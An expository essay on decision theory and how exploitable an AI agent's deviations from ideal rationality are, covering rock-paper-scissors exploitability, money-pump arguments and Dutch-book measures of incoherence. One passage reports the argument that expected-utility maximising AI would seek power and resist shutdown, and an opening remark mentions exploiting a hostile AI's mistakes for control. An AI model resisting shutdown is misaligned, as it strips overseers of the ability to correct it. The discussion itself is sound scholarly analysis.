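# How far AI mistakes relative to ideal rationality create exploitable weaknesses

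## What counts as ideal rationality, and when is a mistake exploitable?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or a language model that buys things for someone. Meeting the theory's standard of perfect choice would take more knowledge and computing power than any physical machine has, so every actual AI system makes mistakes by that standard. It is much less obvious that anyone else can exploit them, because a mistake can be harmless, or can do great harm without anyone being able to predict it or bring it about. A company that lets a program negotiate its contracts would want the program's mistakes to be unexploitable, while someone worried about controlling a hostile AI system might hope that its mistakes can be exploited.

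### Perfect choice

The standard rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets it out, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For an act $A$,

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of an outcome if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is a number for how much the agent prefers that outcome. Say someone offers a ticket for 4 points that pays 10 points if a fair coin lands heads. The buyer ends up 6 points ahead or 4 points behind with equal probability, so buying is worth $0.5\times 6+0.5\times(-4)=1$. Declining is worth 0. An ideally rational agent that cares only about points buys the ticket, and if the coin lands tails it has lost 4 points without having made a mistake. The expectation runs over the agent's own beliefs, which is why, as Russell and Subramanian (1995),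 in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out, perfect rationality does not require omniscience.

The agent's beliefs must also be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability (giving heads 60% and tails 60% would be incoherent). The agent must revise them by Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to how well it predicted what happened. Suppose the buyer had given a 10% chance to the coin having two heads. After one toss lands heads, that chance rises to $0.1/(0.1+0.45)$, or about 18%, and a second ticket at the same price becomes worth about 1.9 points. Ideal rationality means having coherent beliefs, updating them by Bayes' rule and always choosing the act with the highest expected utility, with no limit on computing.

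All this assumes preferences that can be represented by numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified sufficient conditions for this in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists a version of them. The agent can rank any two prospects, its rankings never run in a circle, no prospect is infinitely better than another, and mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse their order. An agent whose preferences do run in a circle may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers still argue about the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) names infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as the main sources of trouble for expected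 utility, but also calls it the prevailing theory.

An outsider needs to know an agent's utilities before calling its choice a mistake. Daniel Bernoulli's example from 1738 is a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, on sale for 9,000. The ticket's expected payout is 1,000 ducats more than its price. It makes sense for a rich man to buy it and for a pauper to refuse, because the ducats the pauper could lose matter far more to him than the ones he could gain. Games with a point score avoid this difficulty, as long as the players want only points.

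### Why every real agent falls short

Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program could in principle work out the right move from the rules alone, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed in the 1960s that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to follow the theory of ideal rationality in full, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

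Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, spent much of his career on the gap between ideal and real decision-making. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), his Nobel lecture, describes the classical model, in which the chooser knows every alternative, can compute what each would lead to, and compares the results on one consistent scale. Real choosers have to search for alternatives, foresee consequences imperfectly, and often have no common scale. Simon had seen this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two public agencies ran the playgrounds together and kept quarrelling over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. His economics books suggested balancing the marginal return on one against the other, but the managers couldn't do this because nobody could measure those returns. Simon used the term "bounded rationality"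 for deciding as well as limited time, memory and information allow. His best-known account of how it works is satisficing, in which the chooser sets a level of aspiration, searches, and takes the first option that meets it.

Russell and Subramanian apply the standard of rationality to an agent's program rather than its individual actions. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. Such an agent still makes errors that a perfect reasoner would avoid, but its designer could not get a better overall result without a better machine. Mistakes alone are therefore poor evidence of bad design, and they do not establish whether an opponent can exploit them.

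### Suboptimality, exploitability and relative efficiency

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show the difference between these ideas. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. The winner takes 1 point from the loser and a tie scores nothing, so this is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a program's policy, the rule by which it picks a move, is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds, loses 30% and ties the rest, gaining an average of 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock would average 0 points, and always playing scissors would lose an average of 0.1, so paper is the best reply.

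Suboptimality is the gap in expected utility between what an agent does and the best it could have done. Refusing the coin ticket, for instance, is suboptimal by 1 point. Suboptimality measures the agent in its actual circumstances, including whatever opponent it faces.

Exploitability replaces the actual opponent with the worst possible one. In any finite two-player zero-sum game each side has a policy that secures a certain average payoff whatever the other side does. Game theorists call that payoff the value of the game, and *Approximate exploitability* (2020) states the guarantee formally. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and the only policy that secures it is to play each move a third of the time at random. The exploitability of a policy $x$, in the definition that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses, is the value of the game minus the policy's worst-case payoff:

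$$\text{exploitability}(x)=v^*-\min_{y}u(x,y),$$

where $v^*$ is the value, $y$ runs over everything the opponent might do and $u(x,y)$ is the average payoff to the player using $x$. For the program that leans towards rock, the worst case is $-0.1$ and the exploitability is 0.1.

A uniformly random player earns 0 on average against someone who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would earn 1, and an ideally rational player would be doing that after seeing a dozen rocks in a row. The random player therefore misses the largest gain available, yet no opponent can win points from it on average. The reverse also happens, as the last two rows of the table show (all figures are average points per round).

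| Program's policy | Opponent's policy | Program earns | Best available | Suboptimality | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Always rock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | Always paper | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always rock | Always scissors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The program in the bottom row has a perfect record even though its policy is the worst possible. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability because a test against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that have only found those opponents' quirks. Low exploitability does not mean that an agent is good at beating weak players either, so *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) separately measures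 "gain", which is what a policy earns above the value of the game against an opponent of bounded rationality. The uniformly random player, for example, has zero exploitability and zero gain.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the average and worst-case results of 43 programs in matches of 1,000 rounds. Most of the programs were entries to a competition from around 2000. Always playing rock lost an average of 610 points a match against these programs, and all 1,000 to its worst opponent. Choosing moves uniformly at random averaged 0. Its worst result was a loss of about 9 points, which is noise because its expected score against any opponent is zero. Greenberg, which won a second competition, predicts its opponent's next move from the history of play. It won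 an average of 288 points a match and lost fewer than 4 to its worst opponent.

That last number is a lower bound, because a program outside the collection might do much better against Greenberg. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms against each of the 43 programs separately, the most successful algorithm took an average of 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the most successful existing program. An agent's measured exploitability therefore depends on which opponents it has been tested against. The problem is more basic for trade or negotiation, because outside zero-sum games different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, so there is no single value to measure the loss from.

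An agent is efficient relative to an observer, in some domain, if the observer cannot predict its errors or find a better strategy for its goals. The idea comes from financial markets, where the price of a heavily traded share is often wrong but hardly anyone can tell in advance in which direction. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies it to chess. When the former world champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, an ordinary player should suspect their own analysis. Carlsen is efficient relative to that player but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Someone only moderately better than the observer is not efficient relative to them, because some of the apparent blunders that the observer spots will be real. The claim that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to all of humanity is much more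 contested.

A program can be highly exploitable and still be hard for a particular opponent to exploit. One of the 43 programs, PiBot, plays a fixed sequence that its author derived from the digits of pi. An opponent who knows the sequence can win all 1,000 rounds, so PiBot is as exploitable as a program that always plays rock. But an opponent who only counts throws and looks for patterns will probably find none, and to that opponent PiBot's next move is effectively random. Spotting an inefficiency also isn't enough to profit from it. Every spectator can see that a random player facing endless rocks should switch to paper, but none of them can use that knowledge to win points.

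### From a mistake to a profit

The formal definition of exploitability assumes an opponent that knows the agent's policy exactly and computes the best reply to it. Experimenters can sometimes arrange this. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had language models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probability of each of their moves. If rock had a 90% probability, the program played paper. Most opponents don't have this access. In practice, an agent is exploitable if an opponent with a stated, limited amount of knowledge, skill and computing power can make it lose. This requires all four of the following: the mistake harms the agent, the opponent can predict it, the opponent can bring about the situation in which it occurs, and it lasts long enough to use.

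How much a mistake hurts a player depends on the opponent. The program that leans towards rock loses nothing on average by doing so against an opponent that plays uniformly at random.

An opponent who only counts a player's moves can miss a pattern that makes the player predictable. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, gives the example of a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. The totals approach one third each, as they would under perfect play, but an opponent who notices the order can win a point every round. Ganzfried also tested records of 500 people, each playing 50 rounds against a computer, and found departures from uniform random play in 195 of them. Of those, 168 had unremarkable move frequencies and failed only the test on the order of their moves.

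Sometimes no amount of watching an opponent helps. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024), a player sees every move but never learns the score or the rules of who beats whom. The opponent might always play the best reply to the player's last move, or it might always play the worst reply in a version of the game with wins and losses swapped. The player could easily beat either opponent if it knew which one it faced, but their moves are identical, so it cannot tell them apart and cannot guarantee a profit.

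In plain rock-paper-scissors, every round is the same, so it is trivial to bring about the situation in which a program errs. That changes if the program errs only after certain events. Suppose it plays uniformly at random, except that it always plays rock after its opponent has thrown scissors twice in a row. The opponent can repeat scissors, scissors, paper and gain an average of one point every three rounds. If the trigger were five ties in a row, the mistake would be the same and just as predictable, but nobody can force a tie against a random player, and a run of five takes an average of 363 rounds to occur. The opponent's profit would fall from a third of a point per round to less than 0.003.

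Then there is duration. The opponent who always plays paper against the 40-30-30 program earns 0.1 points a round, but single rounds swing between winning and losing a point, with a variance of $0.4+0.3-0.1^2=0.69$. After $n$ rounds the expected profit is $0.1n$ and its standard error, the usual size of the swings due to luck, is $\sqrt{0.69n}$. The profit stands two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when

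$$n=\frac{4\times 0.69}{0.1^2}=276.$$

An opponent who already knows about the lean profits on average from the first round. One who has to learn it from results needs hundreds of rounds, and halving the edge roughly quadruples that number, to about 1,090. This is also a reason to be cautious when Ganzfried concludes that the remaining 305 people, 61%, were following the uniform random strategy. Over 50 rounds, the 40-30-30 program would lose 5 points to the paper player on average, but luck would move the total by about 6, so a lean of that size could easily go unnoticed.

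An opponent's mistakes may also change while someone is exploiting them. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) notes that a model of an opponent can be wrong even if its method is sound, because small samples are noisy and the opponent may be improving or adapting. In share trading, exploiting a mistake corrects it, since buying an underpriced share pushes its price up until it is no longer underpriced.

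Exploiting a mistake also carries risk. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that, in games generally, a best reply earns the most against the expected opponent but can be highly exploitable if that expectation is wrong. The player choosing paper stands to gain 0.1 points a round, but would lose a whole point a round if the opponent switched to scissors. One compromise in the literature is to plan for an opponent who behaves as predicted with probability 95% or 99% and otherwise plays the most damaging reply. This keeps most of the gain and makes the worst-case loss much smaller.

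Two questions about AI systems are whether suboptimality implies exploitable mistakes, and whether learning by trial and error produces exploitable mistakes large and frequent enough to matter. In rock-paper-scissors, a uniformly random player can be suboptimal but cannot be exploited. That game has a simple safe policy, however, and nobody knows one for most of what people want AI systems to do. As for trial and error, a learner has to try actions before it knows whether they are good. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, cite the random moves of programs that learn from reward as a case of "irrational" behaviour that serves to raise the reward in the end. Theorists measure the reward lost during such learning as regret, meaning how much less the learner earned than the best single fixed action would have earned over the same rounds. A learner can have high regret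 even if nobody could have exploited its mistakes.

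## Do inconsistent preferences expose an agent to a sure loss?

Contradictory preferences look more dangerous than the mistakes of a uniformly random rock-paper-scissors player, which no opponent can turn into points. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can apparently take its money without relying on luck. Several writers on AI have concluded that capable systems will end up free of such contradictions. There are problems with both the argument that these preferences lead to a sure loss and the conclusion about capable systems.

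### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are conditions on preferences over prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, or a single certain outcome. An agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The examples of violations below come from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson.

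- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone who simply can't compare an apple with an orange violates this.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, but can taste two. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefers three to one.
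- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the probability goes to the same third prospect. Many people would take \$1 million for certain over an even chance of \$3 million. Someone who does so, but prefers a one-in-three chance of \$3 million to a two-in-three chance of \$1 million, violates independence, because the second pair is just the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing added to both.
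- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and another is bad enough to lose to it. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, violates continuity if no risk of death is small enough to accept for the second bar.

### Trading in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and 100 pence. A trader offers a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, and finally the original apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with its original apple and 97 pence. The trader has his banana and carrot back, so he can repeat the cycle. After 33 cycles, the agent has an apple and one penny.

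In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley traces the argument's application to AI to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro claimed that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, later described a family of "coherence theorems" pointing the same way. The argument is that anyone can lead an agent that violates an axiom into a sure loss, and that sufficiently capable AI won't let this happen, so it will satisfy the axioms and behave like an expected-utility maximiser. The claim that capable AI will avoid such losses relies on the effort that goes into making AI competent. Developers drop systems that perform badly, customers prefer ones that don't waste money, and AI systems may increasingly help to improve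 their successors.

If this argument is right, nobody should count on finding contradictory preferences to exploit in a very capable AI. Thornley notes that its proponents usually add that an expected-utility maximiser is likely to seek power and resources and resist shutdown.

### Agents that look ahead

The trader's scheme works only if the agent treats each offer as the last, an objection raised in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about Gustafsson's book. An agent that knows all three offers are coming can reason backwards from the final one. If it held the carrot, it would pay a penny for the apple, so accepting the carrot would leave it with the apple and 3 pence poorer. The agent would rather stop at the banana, so it buys the banana for a penny and refuses the carrot. It has lost nothing, since it preferred a banana to an apple by more than a penny.

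Gustafsson accepts this, and builds a different scheme that works on agents with foresight. The agent again starts with the apple and knows what is coming:

1. The trader offers to go away for a penny, leaving the agent with its apple.
2. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a carrot for the apple.
3. If the agent refuses that too, the trader offers a banana for the apple, and after that there are no more offers.

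The agent would take the banana at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between a carrot and a banana, and the agent prefers the carrot. The first offer is then a choice between paying a penny to keep the apple and ending up with the carrot. The agent prefers the apple even at that price, so it pays the trader to go away, although it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the agent pays more than \$1,000,000 for what it already had, provided that small differences in money don't change its preferences.

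A similar money pump works against agents who violate independence. The person with the odd preferences about \$1 million and \$3 million might, for example, have a ticket that works in two stages. It has a two-thirds chance of surviving the first stage and then an even chance of paying \$3 million, so his overall chance of \$3 million is one in three. He knows that if the ticket survives, a trader will offer him \$1 million for it and he will accept. He therefore really has a two-in-three chance of \$1 million, which he likes less than a one-in-three chance of \$3 million. So he will pay the trader a fee in advance not to make the offer. Whatever happens next, he is worse off by that fee than if he had kept the ticket and refused the million.

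These schemes are demanding for a trader to carry out. In the fruit case, he has to know the agent's preferences and convince it that the later offers will come in that order. Gustafsson doesn't see this as a problem, because he wants to show that such preferences are irrational and considers the likelihood of facing a money pump irrelevant to that. He explicitly doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But the likelihood of facing a money pump does matter for judging whether an AI will lose money.

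An agent might also resolve to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer the agent would have to turn down a banana it prefers to its apple, for the sake of a plan that no longer serves its ends. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, they are no longer circular, and the case against circular preferences has succeeded. This is a reasonable argument about rationality, but it doesn't prevent an engineer from building a resolute agent. A shopping program that decided at the start to refuse all three offers, and couldn't revise that decision, would keep both its apple and its penny even if its preferences were circular.

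### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's main objection is that the theorems cited for the argument don't establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the axioms to expected utility but doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding policies that another policy beats, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley also argues that Omohundro's own derivation overlooks completeness and continuity.

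Completeness matters most here because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms, in the versions that expected utility theory needs, all assume it (though his money pump against circular preferences does not). An agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because there are two ways of not preferring either one. Someone choosing between two pots of \$10 is indifferent, and would prefer either pot if it held an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make them prefer it. Philosophers call this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out by requiring either a preference or indifference between any two options.

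A trader could try to exploit the gap by giving the agent the album for its egg, then offering the egg back for the album plus a dollar. The agent has no objection to either trade on its own, and if it makes both, it has its egg back and is a dollar poorer. But it has no particular reason to accept either. If it stops after the first, the trader has merely exchanged an album for an egg, so Gustafsson himself considers the scheme an implausible way to make money.

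Thornley proposes a rule that blocks it completely: the agent never chooses anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent won't accept the egg less a dollar, so it keeps the album. The rule is attractive because it never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can see the offers coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and can now choose B or C, and that it likes B less than A. The rule requires it to take C. That would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have turned down A to choose between two options it liked less.

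Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme intended to force the loss. The agent holds the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one. The offers, in order, are to pay \$1 and keep the egg, to pay \$2 and keep the egg, to swap the egg for the album, and to swap the egg for the album and pay \$1. The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so it could end up paying \$1 for an album it could have had for nothing at the third. A cautious agent therefore accepts the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less \$2 and the album, which is another gap, so the agent might pay the \$2. To rule this out, it accepts the first offer and pays \$1.

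An agent with Thornley's rule can safely decline an offer, because it wouldn't pay \$2 after refusing to pay \$1, or pay for an album after refusing it for free. Gustafsson answers that options no longer available are a sunk cost, and that a rational agent looks only at what it can still get. Thornley replies that the argument about AI is a prediction, and that an advanced AI could well follow the rule, whether or not rationality demands it, because doing so prevents losses and sacrifices nothing. Thornley's position seems stronger on whether anyone can take the agent's money. The rule does require memory, though, so a system that starts afresh with each customer can't apply it from one customer to the next.

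Some defences against a sure loss make an agent miss gains. Thornley discusses an alternative from the AI researcher John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. The agent with the egg would then refuse the album even if it knew that the next trade would give it the egg plus a dollar. Forgoing the dollar is suboptimal, but the agent loses nothing it already had.

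One critic in the comments under Thornley's post called the title "straightforwardly wrong", arguing that the theorems are real and do bear on coherence. He found completeness quite reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. He also doubted that the people Thornley quotes ever claimed that every advanced AI must satisfy the axioms, because it is easy to imagine a powerful AI that violates them only in some tiny matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that no one has proved even the weaker claim that every violator would lose out in at least one possible situation. The critic's point about tiny violations still matters, because it means that an AI may fail to be an expected-utility maximiser in the strict sense and yet give its opponents no practical way to exploit it.

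### Who would run the pump?

In a paper that Riley Harris has summarised for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that every step from exploitability to expected utility fails. First, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing is what he calls quasi-exploitation. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to avoid any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. It will pay the same penny to remove a 10% risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. A trader can therefore collect a penny for removing almost no risk, but the agent does get some protection in return, and occasionally that protection prevents the terrible outcome. Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms, also describes his argument for continuity as only "almost" a money-pump argument.

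Such an agent is hard to get rich from in any case. A swindler might offer it a tiny chance of infinite good for £100, but an agent that cared about infinite good would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could buy a better chance elsewhere.

Bales also doubts that capable AI will avoid exploitation in the technical sense, partly because companies don't avoid it. For example, a board of three might be choosing between factory sites X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member is consistent, but by two votes to one the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards vote by majority even though firms face fierce competition. This is only suggestive evidence, since it doesn't establish how often boards actually have circular preferences. But if outsiders could easily make money from such preferences,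 one would expect majority voting to be less popular.

An agent loses nothing from an inconsistency unless someone exploits it or accidents have the same effect. To run a money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods involved. If an AI has circular preferences involving a rare mineral, only a person with access to the mineral can profit. Accidents can lead an agent round the circle only if the circle involves choices that come up naturally. AI may be more exposed than people to someone learning its preferences, because an adversary who obtained its code could study them directly.

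Removing inconsistencies also has drawbacks. Doing it for every conceivable situation is computationally intractable, and the same effort could instead make an AI better at other things, such as understanding finance. There may be a trade-off between handling complicated information and choosing consistently, since animals tend to make more consistent choices than humans. An agent that removes the circularity in its own preferences also has to give up one of them. If the fruit agent builds a successor that prefers carrots to apples, the successor will sometimes pay for a carrot when its maker would have preferred the apple.

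Satisfying all four axioms doesn't protect an agent from people who know more than it does. The ticket described earlier costs 4 points and pays 10 if a coin lands heads. Suppose an ideally rational buyer thinks the coin is probably fair but sees a 10% chance that it has two tails. The buyer values the ticket at 4.5 points and takes it. The seller knows that the coin has two tails. After the first loss, the buyer's estimate of the ticket's value falls to about 4.09 points, which still justifies buying another. The estimate falls below the price, to about 3.46, only after the second loss. The buyer has followed Bayes' rule and maximised expected utility throughout, and the seller has made a certain profit of 8 points. Most real exploitation relies on superior knowledge, false information, threats or economic power, which can work even on an AI without circular preferences.

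### How strong is the pressure towards consistency?

Bales finally questions how much we would learn from the conclusion, since almost any behaviour maximises expected utility for some set of goals. The fruit agent that traded its way back to its apple might have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case the 3 pence it paid was a fair price for getting them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses the similar case of a traveller who pays an airline to fly her to Paris and then pays again to fly home. She hasn't fallen for a money pump, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

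Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks consistency is still a meaningful idea despite this. She focuses on whether an agent's behaviour fits its actual internal preferences. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership for its user at \$5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for \$7, and then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program might have wanted that exact sequence of deals. But if it wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

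Grace describes three ways such a reason could lead to change. The agent might revise its own preferences, its makers might correct it or select a more consistent version, or it might lose out to consistent competitors. She expects this to push AI towards pursuing its goals more effectively, because an agent that works for something on some days and against it on others gets less done. But she doesn't know how strong this pressure is. It hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, although software may be much easier to revise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise suggests only a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence.

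Bales reaches a similar conclusion. He allows that optimisation will push AI towards immunity to exploitation, especially in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk, which could well include dealings with humans. A commenter on *Linkpost: Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a forum post announcing his paper, adds that an observer who can't exploit an AI may still do best to treat it as a maximiser. This is close to the idea of relative efficiency, and the AI could still have many flaws that the observer can't see.

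The pressure comes from losses that happen or that developers think to test for, so it should be strongest against money pumps that somebody has already tried. An inconsistency that has never caused an AI a loss could survive a great deal of training and remain exploitable if someone eventually worked out how to use it.

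## How much can be taken from an agent that is only slightly inconsistent?

An inconsistency that survives training may still be worth very little to whoever finds it. Its value is easiest to calculate when the inconsistency is in an agent's beliefs, because the probability an agent gives an event can be treated as its fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens.

Suppose an agent gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of losing it. By its own estimate, a ticket that pays \$1 if the candidate wins is worth \$0.60, and so is a ticket that pays \$1 if the candidate loses. If a trader sells it both tickets, the agent pays \$1.20 and gets \$1.00 back, losing \$0.20 whatever the result. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable given the agent's stated probabilities but that together guarantee a loss. If the two probabilities had added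 up to less than 100%, the trader would have bought the tickets from the agent instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that whenever the odds at which someone will bet break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side.

An agent that says 51% and 51% pays \$1.02 for the two \$1 tickets and loses \$0.02. The theorem applies equally to both agents, although the 60% agent loses ten times as much. The raw loss is also a poor measure of inconsistency, because it depends on how much the trader bets. If each ticket pays \$1,000 instead, the 51% agent loses \$20, a hundred times what the 60% agent lost. To compare the two agents, one has to divide each loss by the size of the bets.

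### Loss relative to the stakes

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, define an agent's rate of incoherence as the largest sure loss that a trader can force on it, divided by a measure of how much is at stake. They allow several such measures. One can count the face value of each ticket, the most the agent could lose on it, or the most the trader could lose on it. The last two are the deposits that each side would have to put up to cover its bets. One can then either add these amounts up over all the bets or take only the largest. That makes six rates for the same beliefs:

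| Measure of the stakes | Rate at 60% and 60% | Rate at 51% and 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Face value, added up | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Face value, largest bet only | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Agent's possible loss, added up | 0.17 | 0.020 |
| Agent's possible loss, largest bet only | 0.33 | 0.039 |
| Trader's possible loss, added up | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| Trader's possible loss, largest bet only | 0.50 | 0.041 |

All six put the 60% agent further from coherence, but they can disagree about other pairs of agents. For example, the 60% agent is inconsistent about one election, while a second agent might say 55% and 55% about each of ten unrelated elections. Dividing the guaranteed loss by the total face value of the bets gives a rate of 0.10 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. Dividing by the face value of the largest bet alone gives 0.20 and 1.00, because the second agent's ten losses add up while the divisor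 stays the same. Which rate matters in practice depends on what limits the trader. A trader short of money cares about the return on each dollar staked. If the agent instead refuses to sell or buy more than one \$1 ticket on each outcome, dividing by the largest bet gives the trader's total winnings in dollars.

The deposit measures can also fail to distinguish a small overpayment from a large one. An agent that pays \$1.01 for a ticket certain to pay \$1 is sure to lose one cent, which is also the most it can lose, so its loss divided by its own deposit is 1. An agent that pays \$2 for the same ticket also scores 1. Dividing by face value gives 0.01 and 1.00, which is closer to what most people would want from a measure of inconsistency. Schervish and colleagues think that face value has the better mathematical properties on balance, but they retain all the measures.

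The same idea applies to a statistician who always tests hypotheses at the 5% significance level. In one example, the statistician must decide whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1 from a single noisy measurement. With an ordinary amount of noise, the 5% rule makes the same decisions as someone who started out 76% confident that the quantity was 0. With twice the noise, it makes the same decisions as someone who started out 67% confident. This is inconsistent, because the starting confidence shouldn't depend on how noisy the measurement is. A trader who could swap tests with the statistician in both problems could guarantee a profit of up to about 8% of the most the statistician could lose on the swaps. Many careful people have used fixed significance levels without losing money this way, presumably because nobody offers them such swaps.

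A slight inconsistency also leaves the trader little room for error. He can sell the 60% agent up to one and a half times as many tickets on one side as on the other and still be sure of a profit. With the 51% agent, the two quantities must be within about 4% of each other. If he sells 105 tickets on a win and only 100 on a loss, he loses money when the candidate wins.

An agent can protect itself without becoming more coherent by setting different prices for buying and selling, as bookmakers commonly do and as Schervish and colleagues allow. Suppose an agent assigns a 51% probability both to an event and to its negation, and trades tickets that pay \$1.00 if they win. If it buys only at 5 cents below its estimate and sells only at 5 cents above, it pays \$0.92 for a pair of tickets worth \$1.00, or charges \$1.12 for the pair, so it can no longer be Dutch-booked. An agent that assigns 60%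 to each outcome and uses the same margin still pays \$1.10 for the pair and loses 10 cents. A trading fee has the same effect as a margin, so a small inconsistency may be worth nothing to an exploiter if the fee exceeds what the inconsistency yields.

A small loss per trade can still add up to a large total. An agent without a margin that loses \$0.02 on each pair of tickets will lose \$200,000 on ten million pairs. A program that trades automatically and never reviews its results could lose that much quickly, whereas a person would probably notice first.

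### Coherent beliefs can still be wrong

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel uses measures of this kind to explain why anyone who can't be perfectly rational should try to become less irrational. She notes that the many ways to measure distance from coherence can rank the same beliefs differently. But she argues that if an agent shifts its probabilities in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, on a suitable measure of distance, each step shrinks the sure loss and is guaranteed to make the beliefs more accurate.

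An agent can also become less inconsistent without lowering the rate at which it can be exploited, measured here as the trader's guaranteed profit divided by the total face value of the tickets. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which exactly one of three events must happen, and an agent assigns them probabilities of 10%, 80% and 70%. A trader who sells the agent a \$1.00 ticket on each event collects \$1.60 and pays out \$1.00, a rate of 0.20. Selling only the last two tickets guarantees a profit of at least \$0.50, a rate of 0.25, so the trader does best by ignoring the first event. If the agent lowers its 10% to zero, its probabilities add up to 150% instead of 160%, but the trader's best rate is still 0.25.

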